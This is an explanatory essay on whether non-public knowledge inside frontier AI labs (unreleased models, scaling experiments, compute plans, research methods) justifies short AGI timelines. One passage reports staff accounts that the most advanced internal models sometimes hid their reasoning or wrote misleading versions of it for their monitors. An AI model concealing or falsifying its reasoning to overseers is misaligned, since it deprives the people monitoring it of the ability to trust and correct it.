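# What private knowledge inside frontier AI labs could justify short AI timelines

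## What insiders can see and why it might matter

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The milestone people argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A short timeline puts the milestone within a few years. Short timelines are common at the frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if the trend of the past decade continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Researchers outside the labs have tended to give later dates. When the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked 2,778 published researchers when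 there would be a 50% chance of AGI existing, the median answer was either 23 or 92 years away, depending on how the question described AGI. Many of them would probably give earlier dates today.

One possible reason for the gap is that Amodei can look at models that nobody outside his company has used. He is an insider, meaning a person with access to a frontier lab's non-public models, data or plans. If insiders expect AGI soon because of what they have seen, outsiders should probably shift their own timelines somewhat towards those of insiders. But insiders might also expect it soon because people who already believed in short timelines were the ones who applied to work at the labs, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence for outsiders.

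### The dispute over secret reasons

The worry that short timelines rest on reasons nobody will share predates ChatGPT. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, announced that it would stop publishing most of its results. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), wrote in the announcement that many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was moving. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) noted that OpenAI's charter already said the company expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

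In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published a blog post called "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor argued that active pressures were distorting opinion towards short timelines, and complained that people passed on alarming dates but kept the supporting arguments secret, so nobody else could check them. Some readers disagreed, and one suggested that people in a field can have ordinary reasons for settling their disagreements privately, without any conspiracy of silence.

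There is also a decent case for the secrecy. Someone who has found a technique that would speed up AI, and who thinks fast AI is dangerous, should keep quiet about it. But someone with a poor argument, or none, can give the same excuse, and a listener can't tell the two apart. Soares described the work MIRI was withholding as theoretical research on making AI systems understandable, which he expected most outsiders to find of academic interest only. That is quite different from evidence about when AGI will arrive, and MIRI had no frontier models to study.

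Years later, people were still complaining that when they asked on AI forums for the case for short timelines, a common answer was simply that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to believe timelines were short.

The best-known version of the insider's claim came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming. He called AGI, which he defined as a model that could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted to alert governments and investors, much as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted Washington to the Soviet threat. He also had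 a financial interest, because he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which by late 2025 was a $1.5 billion hedge fund.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

To judge what these few hundred people might know, it helps to follow a model from plan to product.

Long before the main training run, researchers train many small models to learn which designs and data mixtures are worth trying at full size, and executives commit money to chips, buildings and electricity. Staff can see the experimental results and, if they are senior enough, the budgets, while outsiders see construction sites and hear rumours.

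The model next goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict text. A program shows the model an enormous quantity of writing and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers each time it predicts the next fragment badly. A large run takes weeks or months. Engineers track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and they know early on whether the run is going to plan. At the end they have a raw model they can try out. Buck Shlegeris (2026) writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, regrets not having known during those months how much more intelligent the model was than one might have expected.

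Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or long sequences of actions on a computer, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Companies also use this stage to shape a model's character and its handling of dangerous requests, and they publish very little about how. Staff learn how quickly ability rises with more RL, and where it stops rising. Shlegeris, for example, thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders did that scaling up RL on long tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains. An outsider who had known that would have *lengthened* a timeline that depended on such gains.

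Next the company tests the model for skill, dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Employees often start using it in their own work at this point, so they learn where it fails and how much time it saves them. Outsiders sometimes see results from this stage too. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos a month after it began using the model internally, when it had no plan to release the model.

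Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it themselves, so most of what it can do is no longer secret. How the company built it, including the data mixture, the RL tasks and the failed experiments, can stay private for much longer. Some models never reach the public. The Information reported that in mid-2023 OpenAI scrapped a model codenamed Arrakis, which would have made ChatGPT cheaper to run. Insiders know about the failures as well as the successes, and outsiders who imagine only successes will overestimate the labs' unreleased work.

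No employee sees all of this. Labs keep some projects from most of their staff, and apart from gossip, a researcher at one company learns about the others' work only when the public does. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee knows somewhat more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outside researcher doesn't.

### The kinds of private knowledge

What insiders know falls into five kinds, and each of them reaches a different distance into the future.

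| Kind of knowledge | What an employee might see | What it mainly helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | How a model behaves before outsiders can try it | The next release or two |
| Scaling experiments | How performance changes with computing power, data or size | How good a much larger model will be |
| Compute plans | Commitments to buy chips, electricity and buildings | The size of training runs over the next few years |
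| Research methods | A technique that works, or one that has failed | Whether a present obstacle is about to give way |
| Measurements of AI helping with research | How much of the work AI does, and how much faster projects go | Whether progress itself is about to speed up |

An unreleased model is the most vivid of these and probably the least useful for long forecasts. It shows that the next product will be better, which most people already expected. Compute plans reveal more about later years, because data centres take years to build, but such plans are hard to hide and companies have reasons to talk about them. For example, Aschenbrenner wrote in the first paragraph of a public 2024 essay that another zero appeared on the "boardroom plans" every six months.

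Measurements of how much AI helps with research matter most to the case for short timelines. Many arguments for AGI within a few years depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the work of building better ones. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that this loop was already gathering speed and that AI might be only a year or two from building its successor without human help. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot easily measure how quickly Anthropic's staff work with it.

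### More data, or a different reading of the same data

People can arrive at shorter timelines because they have seen more evidence or because they draw bolder conclusions from public evidence. The second reason is easy to mistake for the first because the people who draw those conclusions often work at the same labs as those who have seen more.

Aschenbrenner's essay is mostly a bold interpretation of the evidence. He says in a note to the introduction that everything in it comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip". Anyone could have done the arithmetic behind his central argument. He estimated that the computing power behind the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and that better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together that is tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years.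 About four years also separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, which he compared to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. With some further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks, he expected another jump of that size by 2027. The few hundred people in his essay had been right before, by his account, because they "trusted the trendlines" rather than because they had secret documents.

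Amodei has far better access than Aschenbrenner had, yet the forecast Axios quoted also relies on a public trend. He wrote that continued exponential progress was "not certain" but was supported by a decade-long record. Only his claim about the feedback loop depends much on what he can see inside his company.

In December 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor doubted that there was much hidden data. Insiders had warned for years that others would worry more if they knew what insiders knew. When whistleblowers came forward, the three wrote, it turned out that they had mostly been speculating like everybody else about the safety of the models themselves. The whistleblowers had, however, revealed new things about how OpenAI handled safety internally. The three also doubted that technical expertise helps much with forecasts that just extend a line on a graph, since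 business and social factors matter at least as much. That seems a little too quick, because somebody who uses new models all day may well get better at judging which trends to trust. This would be a real advantage, even though there is no document to leak.

If an insider and an outsider disagree because only one of them has seen a test result, publishing it should bring them closer together. But even after reading all the same files, they could still disagree about whether a ten-year trend will last another three years.

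### What a piece of evidence is worth

A timeline is most useful when it gives probabilities, such as a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and 50% by 2036, and defines what would count as AGI. A claim like "AGI is coming soon" is hard to check or compare. A single probabilistic forecast is rarely clearly right or wrong, but over many forecasts, things that someone gives a 20% chance should happen about one time in five.

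How much new evidence should change these numbers depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an employee initially gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI will do all the research engineering at their lab by the end of 2029. The employee then watches an unreleased model finish a week-long research project without help. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing this by now is 60%, and if it is false, the chance is 30%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 60 divided by 30, or two.

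Out of 100 possible futures, the claim is true in 20, and the employee sees the successful project in 12 of those. The claim is false in the other 80, and the employee sees the project in 24 of those. The employee therefore sees the project in 36 futures, and the claim is true in 12 of them, so seeing it raises the probability of the claim from 20% to about 33%. If the project had been nearly as likely either way, say 60% if the claim is true and 55% if it is false, the probability would have risen only to about 21%.

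The same private fact can be strong evidence about one question and weak evidence about another, because the ratio depends on both the fact and the claim. Seeing next spring's model early might almost settle how good it will be, yet provide very little evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2036. Keeping a fact secret also doesn't increase its ratio. An outsider who hears only "I have reasons I can't share" has to ask how often people say that when their reasons are bad, which was more or less Taylor's point in 2019.

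### Three positions

Some people think insiders have a large advantage because they see the feedback loop directly, while outsiders see only its products. They also argue that a lab whose AI was speeding up its research might feel less pressure to release its best models, so the gap between what insiders and outsiders know could grow just when it mattered most. Shlegeris accepts this second argument as a warning about the future.

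He thinks the advantage is small for now, though. He estimates that inside access is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months ahead, for a well-connected researcher like himself. Narayanan and colleagues likewise thought insiders were "at most a few months" ahead, because several companies were close to the state of the art and some of them published their models. They considered a few months minor in a three-year forecast.

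The third position is that the shared view inside labs comes mostly from hiring and social influence. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and they then work among colleagues who agree. If so, insiders could be sincere, and even right, but their agreement would not add much to the evidence.

Many sceptics hold both the second and third positions. The third is hard to test. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an analysis of older predictions, found that people working on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. This gap could arise because optimists choose the field or because people who work on AGI understand it better, and AI Impacts said that it could not rule out the second explanation. Social pressure can also favour longer timelines, since a researcher outside the labs risks sounding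 like a crank by predicting AGI within three years but not by predicting it in thirty.

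## Unreleased models, research secrets and compute plans

An insider's advantage from a private fact depends partly on its lead time, or how long the lab knows it before outsiders can learn it. Lead times are easiest to measure for models because companies usually publish the dates eventually.

### How long models stay private

OpenAI's GPT-4 had one of the longest known gaps between the end of training and release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the gap at 218 days. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so by that count its training ended in early August 2022. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test the model that same month, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of company disclosures. So a few outsiders whom OpenAI had chosen probably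 saw GPT-4 long before the public did.

OpenAI kept its next big advance private for longer. The company had used reinforcement learning to train a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and it released the first product of this work, o1, in September 2024. Buck Shlegeris notes that the project, then called Q*, existed by November 2023, at least ten months before o1's release. Rumours about Q* reached the press that November, but readers couldn't tell from them how well the method worked.

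Claude Mythos Preview had a much shorter lead time, at least if the lead ends when outsiders can read about the model. Anthropic's staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic published the test results six weeks later, on April 7, in its *System Card* (2026) for the model. The lead time was longer if it ends only when the public can use such a model. Cloutier and colleagues count 114 days to the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, assuming Mythos finished training in mid-February.

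| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Q* already exists, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 2026 | Test results, April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | End of training, assumed to be mid-February 2026 | Release of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Just under 4 months |

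Some outsiders wait less than the table suggests. According to miclchen, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. More often, outside testers get about a week. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

Lead times have therefore become shorter, but more progress may now happen in each day of lead. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that a new frontier model came out every 213 days on average in the GPT-4 era, while OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released one every 51 days. GPT-4's lead time was about as long as the usual gap between releases, while the 114 days before Fable 5 were more than twice the usual gap. Individual releases are probably smaller steps than they were in 2023, so this comparison exaggerates the change. Still, an outsider who is four months behind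 misses more progress in 2026 than in 2023.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause could reverse the fall. Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed legislation. Anthropic had separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work.

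These two decisions affect lead times in opposite ways. The pretraining delay means that Anthropic's staff will wait longer to see the next generation of models. The release pause means that if staff already have a model better than the public ones, outsiders will wait longer to use it. Staff can keep working with it in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes only one new restriction on that work, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic applies a new frontier model to research on making later models more capable.

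The announcement also revealed the date of the lab's next big training run, a secret that rivals would like to know. Amodei published it while the delay was still going on.

### What staff say about models they cannot show

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources said that the companies had models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to the sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought researchers could fix this,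 while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

The article contains no measurements, such as the internal models' benchmark scores or how many months ahead of the public models they are, so "far more powerful" could describe a lead of three months or of a year. Two dozen people are enough to establish that stronger models exist, but hardly anyone doubted that. As Mills points out, an unreleased version of Claude had already helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof is better evidence of ability than the interviews because outsiders can check it.

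It's also unclear whether the article should shorten or lengthen a timeline. Staff could be right that their models are unsafe to release even if AGI is still ten years away, because safety depends on how well people can control a model as well as how capable it is. The article said internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. It also said the problem could significantly slow the AI boom, since a company earns less from a model it can't sell and might decide not to train the next one. An outsider who believed all of this might reasonably conclude that present models are better than they had thought and that future ones will take longer.

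### How long research methods stay private

Research methods can stay private for longer than models. The best-documented example relevant to timelines is a rule for allocating computing power.

A lab with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a scaling law, a fitted formula linking performance to computing power, data and model size. It implied that a lab with 100 times the computing power should make its model about 29 times bigger and train it on only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind published a different rule, under which both should grow tenfold. To test it, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed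 better.

Shlegeris writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it, and that it would have been useful for predicting AI progress. Someone who knew it could have worked out that the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, so labs could make better models without buying more chips. That person might also have worried sooner about running out of text, which would have lengthened their timeline. Shlegeris gives no dates, so the lead time is unknown, but at least three companies seem to have found much the same thing, which makes a secret hard to keep for long.

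The o1 method is easier to date. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, along with a paper explaining the training. That was about four months after o1 came out and fourteen months after the earliest date Q* is known to have existed. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI's staff wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the method. If so, insiders can be wrong when they say that everyone in the field knows something.

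### What open-weight models reveal about secrets

The progress of open-weight models gives a rough limit on how long other developers take to match unpublished methods. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers learned in training. If such a model matches a closed one after four months, its developer needed at most four months from the closed model's release to find the same methods, or others that worked as well.

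Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). For each major open-weight release, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model on December 3 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Three earlier flagship models were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out.

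Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

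The lag seems to be shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that open models took about 8.5 months to catch up with the first version of o1, but only 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the present era of AI agents.

These figures are rough for three reasons. First, they count from a model's release, which can be long after the company's staff discovered the method, and Raschka himself warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Second, a developer can match a score without learning how the leader reached it, for example through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Shlegeris thinks open-weight developers have probably used a lot of distillation, so their algorithms are further behind than their scores suggest. Third, public benchmarks are easy to train for. Cloutier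 and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their chosen tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

Differences in computing power can make secrets look *longer*-lived than they are, because open-weight developers often have far less of it, which explains some of their lag. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used less than a tenth of the training compute of GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 has an ECI score of 148, and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, has 150. If the estimates are even roughly right, Moonshot made up for most of the missing compute with good methods, and whatever OpenAI knew that Moonshot didn't can't have been worth very much by then.

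A method that clearly improves a product probably stays exclusive for a few months to a year after the product comes out, plus however long the company had it before then. This limit doesn't apply to a method that a company uses only in models it never releases, because its rivals have nothing to copy.

### Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months

In May 2026, Shlegeris tried to put a single number on all of this. He compared a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, with an employee's normal access, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. Counting only the information he would get from the job, he estimated that the two would be equally useful to him for "making AI go well" if *n* were 2.5.

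He considers three areas:

- **Safety work and corporate attitudes.** Employees know much more than outsiders about how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how their colleagues respond to bad news. He thinks this is the most important part of their advantage. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their minds about the danger of misaligned AI because of it, while others say it made little difference.
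- **Model capabilities.** Employees see new models first, but he ranks this second because companies now tend to release models soon after they finish testing them. Insiders also get surprised. The reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most employees of American labs seem to have expected.
- **Algorithms and architecture.** He thinks this has mattered least. Open-weight models are not far behind and reveal a good deal about how training works, and he can't think of a publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1 that matters for understanding alignment. Chinchilla and the o1 method are among his few exceptions.

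His figure of 2.5 months is an overall judgment, not a calculation from these three areas. He bases it on how few important secrets he can find, how much he hears through rumours, and the fact that an employee learns only one company's secrets. The median view of the lab staff he has asked is similar, though he would like somebody to do a proper survey. The same job would presumably be worth more than 2.5 months to an outsider who has fewer contacts and only reads the news.

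The number doesn't apply directly to timelines. The area he values most, safety work, is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, and he doesn't score compute plans or how much AI is already speeding up a company's research, both of which could matter a lot to a forecast. His estimate is decent evidence that insiders don't see very far ahead, but it doesn't show how much their timelines should differ from outsiders'.

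Shlegeris expected the advantage to shrink at first, because competition was pushing companies to release models faster. He thought OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. Later he expected the advantage to grow, perhaps by a lot, once a company whose AI was speeding up its research had enough of a lead to keep its best models to itself. Companies might also sell finished applications that reveal less about the underlying model, and less gossip might get out. Even if the delay stayed the same, it would do more harm by then, because a faster field changes more in two months. He mentions that transparency rules might counter this, such as a California law that requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

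Shlegeris imagined a company withholding its models because it was comfortably ahead. Anthropic's release pause suggests that the second phase could come sooner and because of safety concerns, even while American labs are, as Amodei put it, "rarely more than a few months apart".

### What a private compute plan adds

Outsiders probably need less inside information about compute than about other areas, at least to estimate the totals. Cloud companies report their capital spending every quarter, chipmakers report their sales, and a large data centre needs land, permits and a lot of electricity. Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so investors will now see its finances regularly too. Forecasts based on this sort of evidence have held up well. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's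 release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection.

An executive can see how the company plans to divide its chips between serving customers, running small experiments and training the next big model. This split can matter as much as the total number of chips. Suppose everybody knows how many chips a company will have next year. Outsiders guess that it will use 10% of them for its largest training run, but the private plan sets aside 40%. The run will then be four times as large as outsiders expect. If training compute normally grows about threefold a year, the company will reach that size a little more than a year early.

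This information can also stay private long after a model's release. In Epoch AI's data, training compute is blank or speculative for most recent closed models, even though some have been publicly available for a year. Outsiders can often learn about a data centre years before it opens, but they may never find out what the company used it for.

Plans change, as Anthropic's delay showed, and an employee who knew only the original schedule for the next pretraining run would now be wrong about it. A roadmap is also evidence of what executives believe. *We are near the end of the exponential*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Amodei, covers whether Anthropic was buying too little compute given its own timelines. A company sure of having AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" within a few years would want almost all the chips it could get. A smaller order might mean that its leaders are less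 confident than they sound. It might equally mean that they are confident but know that being wrong by a year could bankrupt them, so even someone who saw the full purchase plan couldn't be sure what they think.

### An early look compared with news about the rate

Lead times matter less to a long forecast than one might expect. Suppose a milestone is 60 points away on a capability index and the best models gain 15 points a year. They would reach it in four years. That rate is roughly realistic, since GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index when it came out in August 2025 and Mantell and Stewart put the best models at 169 in October 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year.

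Suppose an employee sees a model three months before its release. If the model is on trend, it scores about four points higher than the best public model. Anyone extending the trend would already expect a public model to reach that score in three months, so the forecast doesn't change. An employee who concluded that AGI would arrive three months sooner than forecast would be counting the same progress twice.

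| What the employee learns | Calculation | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The next model is on trend | 60 ÷ 15 | 4 years |
| The next model is 5 points above trend, and the rate is unchanged | 55 ÷ 15 | 3 years 8 months |
| The rate has doubled, but only for six months | 15 points in half a year, then 45 ÷ 15 | 3 years 6 months |
| The rate has doubled for good | 60 ÷ 30 | 2 years |

A single model would have to score 30 points above the trend to cut the wait to two years if the rate of progress stayed the same. GPT-5 is 24 points above the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Learning that the rate has risen is therefore much stronger evidence for short timelines than an early look at a model, provided that the new rate lasts.

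An early look at one model is only weak evidence about the rate. Over three months, a doubled rate would produce a gain of 7.5 points, and the old rate would produce 3.75. Scores are noisy, and Epoch's range for GPT-5 runs from about 146 to 158. If models typically land about four points above or below the trend (a standard deviation of four), even a gain of exactly 7.5 points is only about one and a half times as probable under the doubled rate as under the old one. Somebody who gave a doubling a 20% chance should then move to about 28%. Several models in a row, or direct measurements of the lab's research speed, would be stronger evidence.

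Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar conclusion when they modelled how Anthropic's November decisions would affect the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime and makes up most of the lost time. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic repeated its 14-day wait before using a new model for research throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the waits would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures depend heavily on the group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development,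 but someone who shared those assumptions and learned privately of the six-week delay should hardly have changed their timeline.

Amodei had written two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. Outsiders could check part of this against later benchmark scores and the training-loss records that OpenAI published in November. It was harder for them to judge whether the new pace would last, because they would need to know what was causing it.

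## How scaling experiments predict the next model

A lab can't afford to train its largest model twice, so researchers first train smaller models, measure how performance improves with compute, and extrapolate to the full-sized run. Labs publish few of these results, and the unpublished ones are some of the best private evidence about whether progress will continue at its recent rate.

### Training the small models

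Few companies describe this work in detail. Microsoft AI does in *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on its first in-house reasoning model. The company uses a "scaling ladder", a family of models with the same proportions but different sizes. The smallest uses 365 million parameters (also called weights) for each fragment of text it processes, and the largest uses nearly 36 billion. Within an experiment, every model is trained on the same amount of text per parameter.

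To test a new design, researchers train it at several sizes, because many improvements fade as models get bigger, and compare the results with those of the old design. They score the change by its efficiency gain, which is the compute the old design would need to reach the new model's loss, divided by the compute the new model used. A gain of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30% more compute.

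Small models also need a lot of tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, trying many combinations of training settings at each size. They found no scaling law with 4 combinations per size, one that extrapolated badly with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Outsiders can run experiments this small, since the smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, but they can't run them on a lab's private data and designs.

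### Fitting a curve and extending it

The researchers next fit a curve to the losses of their best small models. A common choice is:

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the model's final loss. L0 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable. The number a is the reducible part of the loss at one unit of compute, and b controls how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.

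Here is an example with invented numbers. A lab counts its largest small run as one unit of compute and plans a final run of 1,000 units. The researchers fit L0 = 1.5, a = 1.0 and b = 0.10, which gives a loss of 2.5 at one unit. At 1,000 units, C^(−b) is about 0.5, so they predict a loss of 2.0. On the usual scale, this means the model typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of about 14%, up from about 8% at a loss of 2.5.

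Suppose the true value of b is 0.09. The final loss will be 2.04 instead of 2.00. To close that small gap, the lab would need about 2,150 units of compute, more than twice what it planned. If it had extrapolated only tenfold with the same error in b, it would have needed 29% more compute than planned.

The researchers might catch this mistake, because the two values of b also imply different losses for the smallest runs. It is much harder to catch when L0 is wrong as well. These two curves fit the same small runs almost equally well:

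| Compute | L0 = 1.5, a = 1.0, b = 0.10 | L0 = 1.0, a = 1.5, b = 0.0715 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.085 | 3.085 |
| 0.1 | 2.759 | 2.768 |
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 1.915 |

If the first curve is right, the lab would need about 6,500 units of compute to reach the loss that the second curve predicts with 1,000 units.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem with real models. Their curves correctly predicted the loss of models about eight times larger than any used for fitting. But when they repeated the fit on separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data and gave very different values for the irreducible loss, so long extrapolations diverged. A rich lab can reduce this error by using larger models in its scaling experiments.

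### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known public test of the method. The company reports that it fitted this kind of curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and that it very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which wasn't in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results.

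OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

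The method extrapolates from small models' success rates, so it works only for problems that small models solve at least occasionally. It can't forecast abilities that small models lack completely, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. It first sees examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. It then has to judge a bet whose outcome doesn't match its quality, such as one with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $10 that somebody took and lost. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

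OpenAI's staff thus had a good estimate of GPT-4's loss well over seven months before its release. Outsiders learned in March 2023 that the method had worked, but they couldn't apply it because OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute. They didn't get a much fuller record of training losses until late 2026.

### The weak step from loss to abilities

Researchers can't tell from a predicted loss of 2.0 whether a model will be able to fix a bug or pass a chemistry exam. They have to predict benchmark scores from the loss, and those predictions are much less reliable than predictions of the loss.

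*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. The study ran five families of small open models on twelve such tests. The probability the models gave to correct answers rose steadily with compute. But a model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one, and the probabilities of wrong answers also change with scale. A bigger model might raise the correct answer from 10% to 20% but a tempting wrong answer from 8% to 25%, and so get wrong a question that the smaller model got right.

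On a test of school science, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers compared this probability with those of the wrong answers, and it fell further when they only marked each answer right or wrong.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were noisy or showed no trend. The results also depended on details of the experiments. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one research group's experiments but not in another's.

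The 39% figure probably understates what a frontier lab can predict. It comes from a single academic project, and some tasks that scaled irregularly there might improve smoothly in other experiments, as CommonsenseQA did. A lab can also average scores across many tests, and averages are usually steadier than scores on single tasks.

Newer results are more encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute without first predicting loss, much as OpenAI had done with HumanEval. Their method was more accurate than the two-step method, in which errors compound, on several popular tests and for models of up to 17 billion parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on other models' training records to predict how scores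 will develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

These methods help most on established tests that current models can already partly do, but there are exceptions. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a model's loss can keep falling while its translations get worse.

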